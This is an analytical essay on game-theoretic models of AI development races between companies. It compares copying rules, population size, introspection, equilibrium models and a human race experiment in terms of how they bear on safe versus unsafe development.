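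In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2021), Han, Pereira and colleagues let SAFE players give up some of their own speed to slow down UNSAFE rivals or speed up SAFE ones. With both effects set at one step per round, pr = 0.75 and β = 0.01, AU's long-run share is 34% when punishers are present and 90% when rewarders are. Punishment that slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little also suppresses UNSAFE play in the innovation zone, which Han and colleagues regard as over-regulation. Rewards do not suppress UNSAFE play there.

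In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) restrict punishment to developers who pledge to play SAFE and then break the pledge. This reduces UNSAFE play in the dilemma zone and leaves developers free to take risks in the innovation zone. The approach works partly because committed players refuse to play SAFE with anyone who hasn't made the pledge.

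In the original model, every developer can race against and copy every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, placed developers on networks. When a few developers had far more connections than the rest, UNSAFE play became less common and the early dilemma zone shrank but did not disappear. The results barely changed on a regular grid, where every developer has the same number of neighbours.

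*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) adds a strategy that most earlier race models left out, in which a player opens with UNSAFE and then copies the rival's last move. In the paper's shorter race, which lasts nine rounds on average, one unsafe round at the start is enough to beat an AS player to the prize and adds only a fraction of the maximum setback risk. Under fairly strong selection, AU is the most common strategy when that maximum is 10%, the new strategy when it is 60%, and CS when it is 90%. Two players using the new strategy never play SAFE against each other, so at 60% conditional behaviour sustains unsafe development instead of restraining it.

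## How well the model's random process fits AI companies

The race results so far assume 100 developers who can all copy one another, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models. To check the results for small populations, the table below changes only the population size, Z, and keeps Han and colleagues' early-race payoffs, with β = 0.1. The takeover chances are for a setback risk of 0.6.

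| Population size Z | Neutral benchmark | Chance that one AU player takes over from AS | Setback risk above which copying favours SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.997 | none |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.635 | 0.78 |

With five developers, a single unsafe one has an 89% chance of taking over. That is only about 4.5 times the neutral benchmark, compared with 63 times in a population of 100.

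The last column comes from the exact condition for one strategy to be likelier to replace the other. If only the prize counts, copying favours SAFE when

pr > 1 − (Z − 2) / [s(3Z − 2)]

For two developers the fraction is zero, so no risk below 1 is enough. Including the small round payoffs lowers the threshold to 0.99 for two developers and 0.84 for five. Developers earn more if all play SAFE when the risk is above 0.33, whatever the population size, so the dilemma zone is wider when there are fewer developers.

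Harming a rival gives a developer a larger advantage in a small population. A newcomer that plays UNSAFE against a SAFE rival raises its own payoff by 9.48 per round and lowers the rival's by 49.2, mostly because the rival loses its half of the prize. Copying depends on relative payoffs, so the rival's loss also helps the newcomer. In a population of Z developers, the newcomer's lead over the average SAFE player is 9.48 + 49.2/(Z − 1). The second term is 0.5 among 100 developers and 12.3 among five.

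These figures still assume that developers race in pairs. If all five are in the same race, SAFE teams get a share of the prize only when nobody plays UNSAFE. UNSAFE teams therefore earn more than SAFE teams in every mixed population, and copying never favours SAFE as long as the prize is all that matters.

The payoffs assume that any two members of the population may race each other for the same large prize, which is plausible for five frontier companies but much less so for 100 assorted firms. This weakens one possible defence of the larger population, that Z isn't meant to count frontier companies. In support of that defence, Han and colleagues write about competition between businesses, nations and regions in many application domains, and a start-up can copy the habits of a leading laboratory.

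### A race that happens once

At a setback risk of 0.9, SAFE prevails in the long run, but a lone AS player takes over an all-UNSAFE population of 100 only about once in 1,060 attempts. If each developer tried a new strategy once a decade and always picked AS, a hundred developers would make ten attempts a year, and the industry would stay unsafe for about a century on average.

A lone AS player is more likely to take over when there are few developers. Among five developers with the same payoffs, it takes over the population 19% of the time, because the first rival that copies it by chance is already a quarter of the remaining population. Five developers make only one attempt every two years, but the expected wait still falls to about eleven years. Both figures depend heavily on β. At β = 1, the chance for five developers is one in 2,400, and the wait is nearly 5,000 years. Inside the dilemma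 zone, at a risk of 0.6 and β = 0.1, the chance is about one in 124,000 even with five developers.

When an AU player takes over a population of five at a risk of 0.6, it takes about 22 steps on average, where a step is one developer comparing itself with another. That is more than four years if every developer reconsiders its approach to safety once a year, or about four months if they reconsider monthly.

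If a race happens only once, where the industry starts and how often companies reconsider their strategies may matter more than the long-run shares, which do not depend on the starting point.

A more basic difficulty is that players in the model compare average payoffs from whole races, including the prize, before they copy. A company cannot learn from the outcome of a race that is still going on, and if it loses a single race for supremacy, it has no second one in which to apply the lesson. The conditional strategy does respond during a race, but to the rival's last move rather than to anyone's success.

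The model makes more sense for a series of races in different areas of AI, with companies carrying habits from one to the next. Han and colleagues describe the prize as supremacy in some domain, and they list as a limitation that general AI may require solving several subproblems, each with its own race and time scale. In such a series, developers could see who won earlier races and copy them. This interpretation also requires later races to have much the same stakes and risks as earlier ones.

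### Copying a rival or weighing one's own options

The Fermi rule assumes that each developer knows what a rival earns. Companies can observe some of this, such as product launches and reported revenue, but the model's payoff also includes the expected cost of setbacks that haven't happened yet. At a setback risk of 0.9, an UNSAFE developer that beats a SAFE one earns 151 per round before any setback, but its expected payoff is 15. A SAFE developer racing another SAFE one earns 51. A developer that chooses whom to copy before the setback will see 151 against 51 and choose UNSAFE, even though this case is in the model's compliance zone.

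A low β can represent random mistakes about a rival's success. It can't represent a mistake that always flatters the same strategy.

Companies may also compare their strategy with other strategies they could use themselves, instead of with another company's results. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe, 2025) uses a learning rule like this, called introspection dynamics. A player picks an alternative strategy at random, works out what that strategy would have earned, and is more likely to switch the higher that payoff is.

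Two developers facing a setback risk of 0.75 illustrate the difference. One plays UNSAFE and earns 37.8, and the other plays SAFE and earns 1.8. Under the Fermi rule with β = 0.1, the UNSAFE developer compares its payoff with its rival's and copies the rival only 3% of the time. An introspective developer in the same position compares its payoff with what it would earn by playing SAFE itself. It would earn 51, because the two would then share the prize without any setback risk. If its probability of switching follows the same Fermi curve, it switches 79% of the time.

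This changes the threshold as well. With A for AS and B for AU, and the payoffs a, b, c and d as before, introspection in pairwise races gives

time at all-SAFE / time at all-UNSAFE = exp[βZ(a + b − c − d)/2]

The ratio is above 1 exactly when a + b > c + d, which is ordinary risk dominance. The threshold for SAFE is therefore 0.78 at every population size, including two. With all five developers in one race, the threshold is 0.94, whereas under copying there was none. So the extra advantage of UNSAFE in small populations comes entirely from the assumption that developers judge a strategy by how well its users do relative to others. This advantage disappears if companies care about their own returns rather than their lead.

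Copying a successful rival also works less well when developers are unequal. A laboratory with far more computing power might win while taking every precaution, and a weaker rival that copied it would still lose. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) point out in *The Cooperation Ceiling* that the same action may give one player a high payoff and another a low one, so copying can lower the copier's payoff. They prove that rules based purely on comparing players, including the Moran process and the Fermi rule, put an upper limit on how common cooperation can be when defectors get higher payoffs than cooperators. Cooperation can exceed that limit under introspection. Their examples are contributions to a common fund, not races, but the proof doesn't require players to be alike.

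Race models have dealt with only some kinds of inequality. Cimpeanu and colleagues let developers differ in how many rivals they are connected to, but give everyone the same prize, market benefit and race length. Modelling differences in money or computing power would require separate payoffs for each developer, and the fixation probability for "one AU player" would then depend on which company played AU first.

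Introspection hasn't been proven to describe people either. Rossetti and colleagues' basic model predicted that people who play two cooperation games at once with the same partner would cooperate more than people who play one. In their experiment with 316 students in the UK, those who played two games cooperated less.

### Companies that plan ahead

Both learning rules use only past or present information. A company deciding how fast to train its next model will probably also consider how its rivals will react. Economists usually model this by calculating an equilibrium, in which every firm's choice is the best one given the others' choices. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) applied this approach to teams racing to build the first powerful AI, where the advantage of finishing first can lead each team to skimp on safety.

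*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a more recent model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely if one of them achieves artificial general intelligence. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

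The copying model and the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give different results for mergers. Under pairwise copying, SAFE is favoured when the setback risk is above 0.78 with 100 developers, but the threshold rises to 0.85 with five. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, fewer firms means less risk. Part of the conflict is only apparent, because Z is the number of developers who can copy one another, not the number competing in a given race. When Han and colleagues increase the number of teams per race, UNSAFE becomes more attractive in their model too. A merger of frontier companies would reduce both numbers, with opposing effects, so the copying model gives no simple prediction.

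The two approaches also differ on whether one company can usefully slow down alone. In the early dilemma zone, a developer that switches to SAFE falls behind, and its rivals have no reason to copy it. In the forward-looking model, a firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly reduces the pressure on its rivals, which then slow down too. A promise that rivals expect the firm to break would not have this effect.

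Giving every firm more resources always speeds up development, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value. Dziuda says that in markets with few firms, extra resources can leave room for both safety and new capabilities. The race model by Han and colleagues can't capture this effect because SAFE has a fixed cost and a fixed speed.

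Some of AI companies' public conduct is easier to explain by planning than by copying. According to the University of Chicago article, leaders of AI companies have called for stronger regulation while investing billions in the technology they warn about. A developer that only copied successful rivals would have no use for such regulation, but one that expected to be forced into a faster race might want it, because rules that bind everybody would let it slow down without falling behind. Companies can also have other motives for supporting regulation, including the hope that it will burden smaller competitors more.

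Copying is hard to prove from companies' conduct. Companies that adopt similar safety policies may be imitating each other, but they may also be responding to the same customers, governments or accidents. Such a common shock is difficult to fit into the model, which has one player change at a time and assumes that new strategies appear independently. Forward-looking models also require assumptions about what companies know. *Information Hazards in AI Races* treats knowledge of rivals' capability as one factor in how much an actor invests in safety. Companies can estimate rivals' capability partly by testing their products, but knowing it is different from knowing rivals' payoffs.

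### What people did in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested a version of the race on people, analysing the choices of 338 participants recruited online and matched in pairs. Each participant played a company developing a technology. In every round, they chose either SAFE, which moved the company one step, or UNSAFE, which moved it 1.5 steps. Players earned 1 each if both chose SAFE and 2 each if both chose UNSAFE. If they chose differently, the UNSAFE player earned 2.4 and the SAFE player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100, or 50 in a tie.

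Only winners could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had played UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play SAFE more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round onwards, participants in both groups played UNSAFE 56% of the time. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they played UNSAFE, but it didn't.

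The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members played UNSAFE 64% of the time, significantly more than members of the other two groups. But 69% of them were from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in those groups. The differences between groups were not significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

The more interesting results come from unplanned analyses. The odds that a participant would play UNSAFE were about 2.4 times as high when a rival had played UNSAFE in the previous round as when a rival had played SAFE. Participants who opened with UNSAFE were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

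Race position had a less consistent effect than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen SAFE, those further behind were more likely to switch to UNSAFE, but this effect was only just significant in one version of the regression and not significant in another. Among participants who had just played UNSAFE, the regression estimated that those further ahead were more likely to play it again.

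Even the influence of the rival's last move is less certain than it first appears. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a type of regression that allows each pair its own general tendency towards UNSAFE. In that type of regression, the effect was much smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. The strongest predictor was the participant's own last move, and people who had just played UNSAFE were less likely to play it again.

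The evolutionary model also matches participants' behaviour only in part. With strong selection (β = 2), it predicts almost no UNSAFE play at a maximum risk of 90%, because conditionally safe players take over, but real participants chose UNSAFE more than half the time. The model came closest with β at 0.01 and a mutation rate of 0.05. Fernández Domingos and Han had fixed the mutation rate beforehand to allow for noisy behaviour.

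A rate of 0.05 means one random change of strategy every 20 steps. For the rare-mutation limit to describe a population of 100, these changes have to be about 100,000 steps apart. At the fitted values, the population is nearly always a mixture of strategies, and no strategy has time to reach fixation. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore calculated the long-run distribution over all mixtures instead of using fixation probabilities.

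A good fit also wouldn't show that people imitate. Each participant ran one race against one opponent, so they couldn't see how earlier players had done and copy them. They could repeat the opponent's last move, but that is reciprocity and doesn't require the opponent to be doing well. The model matched overall rates of UNSAFE play in three groups, but many other models with some noise could probably do the same.

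Applying the results to companies requires a further extrapolation from online participants. Participants decided alone, within two minutes per round, and risked only their own earnings, whereas companies have more time, much more to lose, and boards, investors and employees who may disagree. The experiment also does not cover harm to third parties, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge.

Other experiments raise doubts about the copying rule. Traulsen and Glynatsi (2023), in *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory*, cite work by Jelena Grujić and others to support the view that people update their strategies very differently from what the models assume. They write that fixation probabilities are "of limited use" for understanding a behavioural experiment, and they question whether the rare-mutation approach gives meaningful predictions for one. They also warn against comparing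 only average cooperation levels in experiments and simulations, without comparing how people and simulated players change strategies. Arne Traulsen is not hostile to the method, having helped to develop the mathematics of the Fermi rule.

Han and colleagues could reply that they never meant to forecast behaviour in detail. They call their model a baseline and say they turned to theory because data on the AI race were hard to get, although they also describe the model as "directly useful for policy makers". Their thresholds are more robust than their percentages. For two strategies under the Fermi rule, the threshold is the same at every β and, if mutation is equally likely in both directions, at every mutation rate, so noisy behaviour of the kind seen in the experiment would not change it.

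A smaller β would make the threshold much less informative, though. With five developers, rare mutations and a setback risk of 0.9, which is above the threshold of 0.85, a population choosing between AS and AU spends 96% of its time at all-SAFE if β is 0.1, but 58% if β is 0.01.
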